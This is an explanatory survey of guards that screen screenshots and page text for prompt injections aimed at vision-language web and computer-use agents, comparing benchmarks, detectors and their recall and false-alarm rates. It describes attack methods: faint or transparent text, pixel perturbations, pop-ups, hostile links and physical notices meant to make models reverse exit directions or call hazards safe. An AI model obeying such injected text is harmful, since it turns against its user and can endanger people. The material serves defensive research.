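# Guardrails that read images and text together, and how well they stop injected instructions

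## How instructions in images reach a model, and what a guard is asked to decide

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers use VLMs to build web agents and computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by looking at a page or screen and clicking, typing and scrolling. While working on a user's task, an agent reads pages, emails and images that other people made. Any of those people can attempt a prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content the model reads to make it act against its user's request.

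One defence is to train the agent to resist injected instructions. Another is a guard (many papers say "guardrail"), a separate model or program that inspects content and either allows or blocks it. A context-aware guard inspects the image, the accompanying text and the user's request together. The protected model is the model or agent behind the guard.

### From pixels to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that the software converts into vectors (lists of numbers). To let the model accept pictures, developers add an image encoder, a network that typically cuts the picture into a grid of small squares and produces a vector for each. A 336 × 336 pixel picture cut into squares 14 pixels wide gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors.

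The language model can't take these vectors as input directly, so another component has to convert them. *UNIGUARD* (Oh, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes three open models that do this differently. LLaVA 1.5 uses a connector to join an image encoder called CLIP to the language model LLaMA 2. MiniGPT-4 leaves its encoder and language model unchanged and puts a projection layer between them. InstructBLIP uses a module called a Q-Former, which extracts the image features relevant to the text instruction. In all three, the language model receives vectors derived from the image alongside the user's typed words.

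From that point the model draws on image and text together when it produces each new word. It has also learned to read text in pictures, which users want because an agent needs to read the buttons on a screen. But the input does not record who wrote that text. A chat format can mark where the user's message starts and where an image sits, but a single screenshot may contain a shop's menu, a stranger's review and an attacker's advert. A model trained to follow instructions may follow one it finds in the image. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, cite earlier attacks in which text drawn into an image steered a VLM that would have filtered the same string as plain text input.

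Some injected text is hard for a person to see. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, list faint text in screenshots, instructions that become visible only after software shrinks an image, and small or low-contrast text in medical scans. Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, instead study injections that a human would usually spot, reasoning that a user who has delegated a task is no longer watching the screen.

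### Injections, jailbreaks and harmful content

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model produce content its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the agent processing adversarial instructions from outside "without malicious intent from the user". Harmful-content filtering is a separate task that checks whether a text or picture is objectionable in itself, whoever supplied it.

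Even an excellent filter of that kind can miss injections, because an injected instruction often contains nothing hateful or dangerous. "Upload this document to the shared folder", for example, could be an ordinary request from the user. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao and colleagues observe that existing guard models were mainly built to stop outputs such as bomb-making instructions, and so do little against malicious tasks that look like normal computer use.

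The early multimodal guards belong to that content-safety tradition. UNIGUARD, from 2024, does not return a verdict at all. It adds a fixed pattern of noise to every incoming image and a short string to every prompt, and Oh and colleagues choose both so that the model becomes less likely to produce harmful sentences. For the image, they search for the noise v that minimises

Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | x, a + v), with no pixel value changed by more than ε,

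where the cᵢ are sentences from a list of 574 harmful strings, x is the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) and a is an image built to cause a jailbreak. On LLaVA 1.5 the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 81.61% to 25.17%. Replacing the optimised string with a plain English sentence asking for no harmful content did almost as well, at 25.69%. An attack counted as successful if an automatic scorer rated the reply above 0.5 for toxicity, threats, profanity or either of two similar attributes. By that measure an agent that politely emailed its user's bank details to a stranger would have done nothing wrong.

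Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta released in 2024, labels a conversation about an image safe or unsafe against a list of hazard categories. GuardReasoner-VL, from 2025, writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. Both look for harmful content, and in *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that neither flagged any injections in five test sets.

### The guard's task

*WARD* and *WebAgentGuard* each describe a guard made for injections, and they set up the problem in nearly the same way. The user gives a request I. At each step the agent receives a screenshot S and the page text H, meaning the text taken from the page's HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page. The guard receives the same things and computes

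G(I, S, H) → allow or block.

The guard does not have access to the agent's internal reasoning. In Chen and colleagues' design, the agent proposes an action while the guard inspects the page. The action runs if the guard allows it; otherwise, the system asks the user, who can approve the action or let the task end. When the next page loads, the guard makes a new decision.

A shop page might carry a banner that says "continue to checkout". If the user has asked the agent to buy a pair of glasses, the banner is aligned text, since it fits the request. If the user has asked only what the glasses cost, the same banner is divergent text, which would pull the agent away from the request and perhaps lead it to spend money. A guard that looks only at the screenshot has to give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The same is true of a classifier fed by optical character recognition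 (OCR), software that turns text in an image into characters. Lee and Choi therefore assign the correct label to each pair of request and screenshot, rather than to the screenshot alone.

Nearly every online shop has a checkout button, so a guard that raised an alarm whenever a price-checking agent met one would be unusable. Lee and Choi tell the models they test that ordinary imperative interface text is not by itself divergent. The guard therefore has to distinguish a control that is simply on the page from text that pushes the agent to use it, and reasonable people could disagree about where the boundary is.

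The user's request affects how the agent behaves as well as which label is correct. On VPI-Bench's email platform, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues suggest that replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an injected instruction to send something looks plausible. If they are right, agents are most vulnerable when the injected command resembles the user's request, and those are also the cases where it will be hardest for a guard to tell the two apart.

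The page text matters because HTML can contain things that the screenshot lacks. An attacker can make an element transparent, so that an agent reading the HTML receives its words while the screen shows nothing. The HTML also contains each link's destination. If the buyer's checkout banner led to a stranger's site, its visible words would still fit the request, and only the HTML would show where the click goes. Zhang and colleagues design their attack pages this way, with ordinary-looking notices whose buttons lead to a hostile address.

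A guard that is given "the HTML" may still not see such an address. Chen and colleagues strip tag attributes when they prepare pages for their guard, to keep the input short, and a link's destination is normally stored as an attribute.

The guard also needs the screenshot, because if an advert is an image file, its words exist only as pixels and the HTML may hold only the file's address. A guard that reads only page text therefore misses the advert's instruction. Reading only screenshots misses the transparent element, and in *WARD*, Cao and colleagues criticise earlier guards for both gaps.

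Sometimes H is missing. Zhang and colleagues test computer-use agents that receive a screenshot and no page text, so they could not run detectors that depend on page text with those agents. A command that exists only in the HTML cannot reach such an agent, but if the agent clicks a link, it still goes to the link's hidden destination.

### Counting alarms and misses

Suppose a guard checks 1,000 pages, of which 100 contain an attack. The numbers here are invented.

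| | Attack pages | Harmless pages |
|---|---|---|
| Guard blocks | 90 | 27 |
| Guard allows | 10 | 873 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the guard flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, 27 of 900, or 3%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, 90 of 117, or about 77%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 83%.

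Precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are in the test. If only one page in 1,000 were an attack, the same guard, with the same recall and FPR, would have a precision of about 3%. Precision on a test set of half attacks and half harmless pages is therefore a poor guide to how often an alarm would be genuine in daily use. Recall can also mislead, because a guard that blocks everything scores 100%. Chen and colleagues report only recall on test sets containing only attacks, and add precision and F1 when the set includes harmless pages.

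Many guards produce a score and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless pages, so two guards can differ in recall just because their makers chose different thresholds.

All of these numbers describe the guard alone. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the protected model does what the attacker wanted, which requires the guard to miss the attack and the model to obey it. If those two events were independent, a model that obeys 34% of attacks, behind a guard with 90% recall, would have an attack success rate of 34% × 10% = 3.4%. But they may well be related, because an instruction that blends into the page could get past the guard and persuade the model for the same reason. The true rate would then be higher.

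### Test sets, and how often unguarded agents obey

Five test sets account for much of the published evidence:

- VPI-Bench has 306 attack cases on replicas of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client.
- EIA inserts transparent HTML elements into pages to extract private information.
- PopUp places pop-ups with direct instructions to click on the agent's screen.
- WASP puts human-written instructions into user-generated content such as Reddit comments.
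- WebArena consists of ordinary web tasks without attacks, and researchers use it to count false alarms and tasks that a guard spoils.

VPI-Bench reports an attempted rate, the share of cases where the agent started the attacker's task, and a success rate, the share where it finished. Three language models judge each run by majority vote, and their votes matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions.

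| Agent, with no guard added | Attempted | Completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer-use agent | 44.8% | 33.7% | Cao and colleagues, *VPI-Bench* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, web agent | 87.6% | 77.0% | Cao and colleagues, *VPI-Bench* |

These are simple averages over the five platforms, and they are out of date because both models are from early 2025. The Claude agent already had some protection from a layer built into Anthropic's computer-use system. Adding a warning to the system prompt hardly helped. In *WARD*, Cao and colleagues report that the average rate of completed attacks fell from 33.7% to 33.0% for the Claude agent and from 77.0% to 75.0% for the Gemini agent. Results like these led researchers towards separate guards.

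Newer models from the large companies do much better on the same pages. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reran 25 VPI-Bench cases each on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and each model followed the attacker's instructions in 3 of them (12%). That count includes runs where the agent started navigating to an outside address and then reached a login page, so it is closer to the attempted rate than to the success rate. With only 25 cases per model, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The split by platform may be more informative. Across both models, pop-ups worked in 1 of 30 cases, while instructions inside emails and chat messages worked in 5 of 20.

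Small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can still be easy to hijack. Zhang and colleagues built a web agent and a computer-use agent on one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, and ran both without a guard on attack pages the team had made. The web agent carried out the harmful act in 89.3% of runs and the computer-use agent in 92.0%. These figures cannot be compared directly with Saban's because the pages differ from VPI-Bench's. The notices on Zhang's pages look ordinary, and the harmful act often takes only a click or two.

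A fixed set of pages also cannot show what a persistent human attacker would achieve. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which attempts against computer-use agents succeeded 3.13% of the time overall, with 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers still got Claude Opus 4.5 to misbehave at least once on 13 of the competition's 37 target behaviours, which also covered coding and other tools. Retrying takes little effort, and at 1.1% per attempt, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about two times in three.

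## Extracting text from the image and screening it

The easiest image guard to build and run uses OCR software to extract the words and a text filter to check whether they look like an attack. It doesn't assess the picture itself. Developers already have text filters for prompt injection, and OCR runs on an ordinary processor.

The crudest filter is a list of forbidden phrases. *MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) uses one as a baseline for its own method. The OCR program EasyOCR reads the image, and the guard raises an alarm if it finds a phrase typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. This caught 88% of attacks with no false alarms. But the harmless images are 1,000 photographs of yoga poses and 72 other pictures, and a phrase list can hardly raise a false alarm on a photograph with no words in it. The baseline also seems to have been tested on fewer attacks than the 2,000 in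 the main test, because Li and Li mention 58 misses, which at 88% recall implies about 500 attack images.

### A fairer test set

A useful test needs harmless pages that resemble the attacked ones. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 991 attack texts, 2,707 harmless texts, 2,022 attack images and 948 harmless images. The harmless texts come from the same four kinds of source as the attack texts (comments, messages, picture captions and page interfaces), so a detector can't score well just by learning that captions, for example, are usually attacks. The harmless images are 226 pictures from web pages and 722 screenshots, which show 361 ordinary pages both unaltered and with the numbered boxes that some agents draw around clickable elements.

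Four of the attack families (EIA, PopUp, WASP and VPI-Bench) put text on the page, although EIA's is faint. The other two alter pixels instead. VWA-Adv changes a product photo so that the captioning software some agents use describes it in the attacker's words. WebInject changes pixel values across a page by amounts too small to notice. The attacker calculates these changes using the agent's own model. In both cases a person sees an ordinary picture, and OCR has no injected words to extract.

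Two annotators also found that 601 of the 991 attack texts contain an explicit instruction. The others give misleading information, such as a false price.

Three of the text detectors in the benchmark come up repeatedly in this field:

- PromptGuard is a small classifier that Meta trained on injections and jailbreaks.
- PromptArmor gives the text to a capable general model, here GPT-4o, and asks whether it contains an injection.
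- DataSentinel tells a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key doesn't come back, the model has probably obeyed something in the text, so the guard raises an alarm. Its developers trained the model against a simulated attacker that was learning to avoid detection.

When given clean text, copied straight from the attack and separated from the rest of the page, all three detectors caught more than 90% of the EIA texts that contain an explicit instruction. No detector caught more than 8% of the texts without one. Dropping the explicit commands from WASP's texts roughly halved PromptArmor's recall.

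Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on half of the WASP web-attack texts. It caught 90% of the other half but none of the other attacks.

False alarms were rare for any single piece of text, but they add up across a page. When Liu and colleagues combined all the text detectors and counted an alarm from any of them, the combination flagged 2.5% of harmless comments. The comment pages hold 6.7 pieces of text on average, so they estimate that it would flag about 15.5% of those pages.

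The benchmark also allows a direct comparison between screening a page's text and screening an image of the page. PromptArmor and one of the image detectors both prompt GPT-4o with almost the same question, but PromptArmor gives it text and the detector gives it an image.

| Attack | Recall, GPT-4o given the text | Recall, GPT-4o given the image |
|---|---|---|
| PopUp | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| WASP | 0.61 | 0.93 |
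| VPI-Bench, messages | 0.55 | 0.94 (all VPI-Bench screenshots) |
| VPI-Bench, web text | 0.96 | as above |
| EIA, explicit instruction | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| VWA-Adv, single photos | 0.40 with an explicit instruction in the caption, 0.00 without | 0.03 |
| WebInject | no text to test | 0.00 |

The most striking result is in the PopUp row, where GPT-4o caught 1% of the attacks when given the text and 75% when given the screenshot. As text, a pop-up's request to click something looks ordinary. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher screenshot figure to how much a pop-up changes the look of the page. EIA shows the opposite pattern because its designers made the inserted element blend into the layout. OCR followed by a text filter discards the layout, the information that helped most with pop-ups.

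### Text detectors on OCR output

A guard that works from screenshots gets whatever text the OCR program recovers from the whole page, rather than clean text. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SnapGuard* by running DeepSeek-OCR on WAInjectBench images and passing the results to five text detectors. Their version of the data had 2,185 attack images. They counted eight attack types because they split VWA-Adv into single photos and whole screenshots, and VPI-Bench into web-agent and computer-use cases.

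Average recall was 0.29 for PromptArmor, 0.07 for PromptGuard, 0.02 for both DataSentinel and an older secret-key detector, and 0.00 for a classifier built on text embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). Some of these misses are unavoidable because three of the eight attack types put no readable words in the picture. A text detector that caught everything else would still average about 0.63.

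The remaining gap has at least two causes, which a comparison with the clean-text results helps to separate.

| Detector | EIA, clean text | EIA, via OCR | VPI-Bench, clean text | VPI-Bench, via OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.55 to 0.96 | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| PromptGuard | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DataSentinel | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.39 to 0.86 | 0.00 |

When given OCR output instead of clean text, PromptArmor did about as well on VPI-Bench but lost more than half its recall on EIA. This is consistent with OCR failing to read EIA's text, which is faint, while VPI-Bench's is easy to see.

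DataSentinel probably collapsed on VPI-Bench because the injected text was diluted by the rest of the page. The OCR must have captured that text, since PromptArmor received the same output and found the attack in three cases out of four. In the clean test the injected text stands alone, while in a page's OCR output it sits among menus, prices and product names. A model that has to repeat a key may more easily ignore an instruction in a long page than the same instruction by itself. Better OCR would help with faint text but would not solve this problem.

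### How SnapGuard works

Du and colleagues built SnapGuard to work without large models. It runs two checks on each screenshot, one on the image's texture and one on its text.

The image check converts the screenshot to greyscale and computes the gradient at every pixel, which measures how sharply the brightness changes there. The score is the variance of the gradient's size across the image:

φ(x) = E[‖∇x‖²] − (E[‖∇x‖])²,

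where x is the screenshot, ∇x is the gradient at a pixel and E is the average over all pixels. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a share p of the pixels lie on edges with a gradient of 200 and all the others are flat. Then φ = 200² × p(1 − p). A page with edges at 20% of its pixels scores 6,400, and a sparser page with edges at 5% scores 1,900. Roughly speaking, busy pages score high and plain pages score low.

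Du and colleagues report that attack images tend to have unusually low scores. In their illustrations two harmless images score 17,360 and 16,822, and two attack images score 457 and 2,672. They choose the threshold τ from harmless images so that

P(φ(x) < τ | x is harmless) ≤ α.

With α set to 0.05, τ comes to 4,450. A score below the threshold is suspicious, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

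For the second check, SnapGuard runs OCR twice. The first pass reads the screenshot as it is. Before the second pass, the guard inverts every pixel brighter than 240 on the scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and leaves the others unchanged. Pale grey text at 230 differs from a white background by only 25 levels. After the inversion, the background is black and the text is still at 230, so OCR can read it easily. Ordinary black text on white becomes black on black and vanishes, so SnapGuard keeps the results of both passes. In one example, a government form looked normal and the first pass returned only the form's own words. The second pass recovered instructions for the agent to abandon the user's task.

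SnapGuard then compares the combined text with patterns in four categories: prompts to click or interact, requests for credentials, invitations to follow a link, and attempts to override the agent's instructions. An operator can trace an alarm to the pattern that matched. This comparison takes about a millisecond, while the whole guard takes about 1.8 seconds per image, nearly all of it for OCR. Finally, SnapGuard combines the two checks into a decision.

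Du and colleagues specify that the guard receives only the screenshot, not the user's request, so it can't tell text that aligns with the request from text that diverges from it. The four categories also describe much of the ordinary web, where sites constantly prompt people to click, sign in and follow links.

### What SnapGuard catches and misses

Du and colleagues compared SnapGuard with GPT-4o, which they asked directly whether each image contained an injection.

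| Images | Share flagged by SnapGuard | Share flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| EIA | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| PopUp | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| WASP | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| VPI-Bench, web agent | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| VPI-Bench, computer use | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| WebInject | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| VWA-Adv, single photos | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| VWA-Adv, whole screenshots | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Harmless pictures | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Harmless screenshots | 0.14 | 0.00 |

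SnapGuard's average recall is 0.66 and its average false positive rate is 0.09, which gives an F1 of 0.75. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, has a recall of 0.55, no false alarms and an F1 of 0.71. SnapGuard's lead comes entirely from the two pixel attacks. When the injection is text on the page, GPT-4o matches or beats SnapGuard every time.

SnapGuard's recall on VWA-Adv screenshots is 0.13, and it flags harmless screenshots at a rate of 0.14, so an alarm is no evidence of this attack. When it screens the same altered photos on their own, its recall is 0.75. A plausible explanation is that φ is an average over the whole image, and a product photo takes up only a small part of a page.

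The FPR of 0.14 is also well above the 0.05 target, which applies only to the image score. The text patterns add more false alarms. Averaging in the single pictures lowers the reported figure to 0.09, but the rate for an agent that works from screenshots would be closer to 0.14, or about one false alarm for every seven ordinary pages.

To find out what each part contributes, Du and colleagues removed them one at a time.

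| Version | Average recall | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete SnapGuard | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| No image score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| No contrast reversal | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B judges the text instead of the patterns | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The image score adds 17 points of recall and the second OCR pass adds nine. Replacing the patterns with Llama 3 8B, a small general model, makes both numbers worse, so a language model doesn't necessarily work better than a short list of rules. Extracting the text with GPT-4o or Qwen3-VL instead of the ordinary OCR program raised F1 only from 0.75 to 0.76, so the weak point seems to be deciding what the words mean for the agent.

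Zhang and colleagues tested SnapGuard independently on their own attack pages. It did better than any other published defence they tried when the attacker could not revise the pages. The share of runs in which the agent carried out the harmful act fell from 89.3% to 15.9% for the web agent and from 92.0% to 24.3% for the computer-use agent. When the attacker could revise the pages, the share rose back to around 80%.

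The good result is less encouraging because nearly all the alarms came from the image score and had little to do with the injected text. Uniform borders in the web agent's screenshots pushed most of the attack pages below the threshold. The computer-use agent's alarms often came only after it had reached the attacker's sign-in or permission page, which was sparse, but a legitimate sign-in page can be just as sparse.

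SnapGuard raised no alarm in 60 harmless runs with each agent. Those runs covered only 20 different pages (ten website pages, each with and without a cookie banner), so the result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 14% and does not necessarily contradict the FPR of 0.14. The set also contained no plain sign-in pages, where the image score seems most likely to go wrong.

Other outside evidence is scarce. Cao and colleagues wanted to include SnapGuard in their comparison for *WARD* but found no public source code. Li and Li report that their version of SnapGuard flagged every harmless image in their test. However, that version used two different measures of image texture with different thresholds, so the result doesn't apply to the published method.

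### Masking text instead of blocking the page

A guard can also remove the suspicious words from the image and pass the rest to the protected model. This is useful when blocking the request would leave the user without an answer they need. For example, a blind person wearing smart glasses still needs to know about the stairs ahead when a nearby poster contains suspicious text.

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) printed malicious notices, placed them in real rooms and took more than 200 photographs through Meta's smart glasses. They then asked 12 VLMs questions about the photographs. Different notices were meant to stop the model from describing the scene, make it reverse the direction of an exit, make it call a hazardous path safe, or elicit offensive or biased descriptions.

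Their first defence, TaCo-Guard, finds the text in each photograph with EasyOCR. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then scores each piece of text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to act as a hostile instruction. TaCo-Guard blurs any region that scores above 0.7 and passes the edited photograph to the VLM. The table gives simple averages of the published rates over the 12 models.

| Attacker's aim | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, with TaCo-Guard |
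|---|---|---|
| Stop the model describing the scene | 34% | 4% |
| Reverse the exit direction | 37% | 3% |
| Make a hazard sound safe | 49% | 8% |

Results varied widely between models around these averages. Qwen3-VL-235B obeyed all the notices in these three groups without the defence and 12% to 15% of them with it. Most of the published rates are multiples of about 3.8 points, which suggests around 26 photographs for each model and aim, so small differences mean little. Li and colleagues acknowledge that most of the notices were explicit commands. The scorer would have much less to detect in a sign that only stated something false.

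The second defence works inside the VLM. It feeds the original photograph and TaCo-Guard's blurred copy through the image encoder and compares the resulting vectors. Where a vector differs unusually between the two, the defence moves the original's value towards the blurred copy's, by an amount that depends on the difference. This is meant to weaken the hostile text without erasing everything around it. The defence requires access to the model's internals, which rules out models offered only as an online service.

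Li and colleagues report that attack success on the exit-direction task fell from 34.6% to 7.6% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 3.8% to zero on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both open models. TaCo-Guard alone achieves the same figures on the same models and task, so there is no sign yet that the extra step stops more attacks. The extra step also can't make up for OCR failures, because text that TaCo-Guard misses is present in both copies.

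Both defences can remove words that the user needs. Warnings such as "stop" and "do not enter" are also commands, so a scorer that judges only the words could mistake them for an attack. Li and colleagues say that aggressive masking may remove useful information, but they don't report how much.

Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, do measure it for a related problem, in which misleading words in a picture lead a VLM to a wrong answer, usually without giving a command. They first tested which kinds of edit help, using 600 attacked images. The models answered 57% of the questions correctly with the misleading text in place and 89% on clean images. Changes that left the words readable, such as mild blur, lower contrast or a different font, raised accuracy only to 65%. Deleting, covering, scrambling or replacing the words raised it to 87%. Blurring therefore has to make the text illegible to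 help much, and it then removes as much information as deletion.

To measure how much the defences reduce normal performance, they ran them on harmless images with questions whose answers are written in the picture. Their method, QuISE, prompts the VLM to identify which pieces of text could affect its answer to the user's question. It then makes two copies of the image, replacing those pieces with different irrelevant words in each. If both copies produce the same answer, QuISE uses it; otherwise it keeps the answer from the original image. On Qwen2.5-VL this preserved about 80% of the model's normal score. Deleting the same pieces of text preserved 37 to 42 points less across the three models tested, or around 40% on Qwen2.5-VL. Deletion was only slightly better at stopping attacks, by 0.9 to 2.5 points of accuracy.

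These questions are the worst case for deletion, since every answer depends on text. QuISE never turned a right answer into a wrong one in 9,006 predictions on pictures where the text didn't matter. But when the answer depends on the suspicious words, the answers from the two edited copies tend to differ, and QuISE falls back to the answer from the original image, which still contains any attack text.

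## Asking a general model whether on-screen text fits the user's request

Unlike SnapGuard and the text filters, an ordinary VLM can take both the user's request and the screenshot as input. A developer can turn one into a guard by writing a prompt, without training data or a separate OCR step.

Lee and Choi prompt the model to act as a security guard for a web agent and check whether any text on the page would pull the agent away from the user's request. The prompt lists impersonated authority, urgency, redirected actions and requests for data as signs to look for. The model writes its reasoning, then gives a verdict of divergent or aligned. It also scores the page from 0 to 100 for divergence and, if it raises an alarm, quotes the offending text and draws a box around it.

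A model that receives both the request and the screenshot may still ignore the request. If the attacks in a test look like commands and the harmless pages don't, a model can score well by flagging anything that looks like a command. It would then flag the checkout banner even when the user had asked to buy the glasses.

### Mind2Web-Injection

Lee and Choi built Mind2Web-Injection, released in September 2026, to make that shortcut fail. They started from 2,092 full-page screenshots of real entertainment, shopping and travel sites. For each page, a language model wrote up to five harmless requests, each about something visible on the page. The requests come in five types: a question, a single action, a place to navigate to, a sequence of steps, and an action with a restriction, such as sorting by price without changing the dates.

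For each request, another model wrote three short texts together: one divergent, one aligned but still worded as a command, and one neutral, meaning unrelated page copy. Writing them together keeps their length, punctuation and tone similar, so the aligned text can look as much like an attack as the divergent one. A VLM chose where to put just one of the three on the page, and a program drew it there, so its exact position is known. The program picked the visual style without regard to the text's label.

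The result is 9,954 pairs of request and screenshot, of which 62% are divergent, 24% aligned and 14% neutral. Of the divergent pairs, 6,168 have a twin with the same request, page, overlay position and overlay style, but with aligned text in place of the divergent text. The page looks almost the same, but the correct verdict changes to aligned.

### Four ways to score a guard

Average precision (AP) measures how well the guard's scores rank attacks above harmless pages. It takes every possible threshold, from the strictest to the loosest, and averages the precision over the gains in recall:

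AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ,

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the nth threshold. Random scores would give an AP of about 0.62, because 62% of the pairs are attacks. An AP of 0.75 is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

Evidence-aligned detection (EAD) is the share of attacks that the guard both flags and locates. It compares the guard's box b̂ with the true box b by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

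EAD = (1/N₊) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = divergent] · 1[IoU(b̂ᵢ, bᵢ) ≥ 0.3].

N₊ is the number of attacks, ŷᵢ is the guard's verdict, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the user has asked only what the glasses cost. The guard gets credit if it flags the page and its box is on the checkout banner, but not if the box is around a photograph of the glasses.

The last two scores test whether the verdict changes when it should. Both start from S, the set of attacks that the guard flagged correctly, and both change one side of the pair so that the text and the request agree:

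CFCₖ = (1/|S|) Σᵢ∈S 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = aligned], with k = T or I.

Counterfactual consistency (CFC) has two tests, and the alarm should disappear in both. CFC_T changes the typed request to one that tells the agent to continue to checkout. The model judges the new request against the text it quoted from the banner, without the screenshot. In CFC_I, the user still wants to know the price, but the banner now invites the agent to view the price details, and the model examines the new screenshot from the beginning. A guard that reacts to the look of the banner will fail CFC_I.

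Neither CFC score counts missed attacks, so a guard that catches very little can still do well on both.

### Results for six models

GPT-5.6-luna is an OpenAI model available only as an online service. The other five have open weights.

| Model | AP | Recall | FPR | EAD | CFC_T | CFC_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.886 | 73.4% | 11.0% | 0.640 | 99.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.769 | 48.2% | 12.6% | 0.453 | 58.7% | 69.5% |
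| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.752 | 54.1% | 17.9% | 0.426 | 55.2% | 60.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.751 | 40.3% | 11.8% | 0.047 | 29.9% | 65.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.726 | 63.4% | 47.7% | 0.018 | 52.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.709 | 42.1% | 17.6% | 0.201 | 89.8% | 46.3% |

The best model misses about a quarter of the attacks and flags one in nine harmless pages. These harmless pages are harder to classify than most web pages because each contains added text.

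Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout have almost the same AP, 0.752 and 0.751, but their EAD scores are 0.426 and 0.047. Llama-4-Scout mostly raises alarms for the right reasons, and its main weakness is producing coordinates. In the attacks it catches, it quotes the right text 91.3% of the time, but its box lands on that text only 11.7% of the time. This matters little for a guard that blocks the whole page, but a guard that masks the offending region would cover the wrong part of the image. Gemma-3-27B has a more basic problem, because it quotes the right text in only 42.5% of the attacks it catches.

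A model can also locate attacks accurately but misjudge whether the text fits the user's request. Qwen3-VL-32B is the best of the six at locating the attacks it flags, with 94% of its boxes on target. But when the request was changed to endorse the command the model had quoted, it withdrew its flag in only 58.7% of cases, compared with 99.9% for GPT-5.6-luna. In the other 41.3%, it still called the banner divergent, even though the user was in effect asking for what the banner suggested.

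GPT-5.6-luna's 99.9% comes from the easier test, in which the model compares two short texts that ask for the same thing. In the image test, it has to find and read new text that fits the request without repeating it, and it dropped the alarm in 79.8% of cases. Some of the remaining cases may be labeling errors, since a language model wrote the aligned texts and people could disagree about whether some of them fit the request.

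The false alarms on harmless pages are consistent with this. GPT-5.6-luna quoted the added text in 81% of its false alarms, and Qwen3-VL-32B did so in 97%. In those cases, the model had found the right text but misjudged how it related to the request. Gemma-3-27B mostly flagged ordinary parts of the interface instead.

### Repairing the box and the comparison

Lee and Choi tried two repairs that need no training. The first, ReadGate, corrects the box but does not change the verdict. It draws the model's box on the screenshot and has the same model transcribe the text inside, without showing it the earlier quotation. If the transcription closely matches the quotation, ReadGate keeps the box. Otherwise, it builds a new one by having the model pick the horizontal band that contains the quoted text, then the finer rows within it, then the columns. OCR then tightens the box around the words. An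 earlier version asked the models whether the quoted text was inside the box, but they answered yes too often.

The next table gives the share of correctly flagged attacks with a good box, at a stricter IoU of 0.5.

| Model | Original box | Always rebuilt | ReadGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 69.7% | 49.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.7% | 44.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.5% | 39.7% | 49.7% |
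| Gemma-4-31B | 25.3% | 48.7% | 49.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 3.8% | 40.7% | 32.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.6% | 29.9% | 27.2% |

ReadGate helps every model, though it adds only one or two points for the two best. Rebuilding every box would make those two models' results much worse, but it is the better policy for the two worst, whose original boxes are rarely worth keeping. ReadGate can't recover an attack that the guard missed, and a wrong quotation makes it look for the wrong text.

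The second repair, CmdCompare, splits the check into three model calls. In the first, the model sees the screenshot without the user's request and quotes any text that might be an injection. The second call, which has no image, reduces each quotation to a single command B, or to nothing if the text doesn't call for an action. The third compares B with the user's request A and judges whether an agent that did B instead of A would deviate from the request. The prompts for the last two calls never mention security or suspicious pages, so the model should be less likely to flag text for its tone.

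| Model | CFC_T | CFC_I | Recall | False alarms on twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 99.9 → 98.7% | 79.8 → 78.6% | 73.4 → 70.0% | 16.6 → 17.7% |
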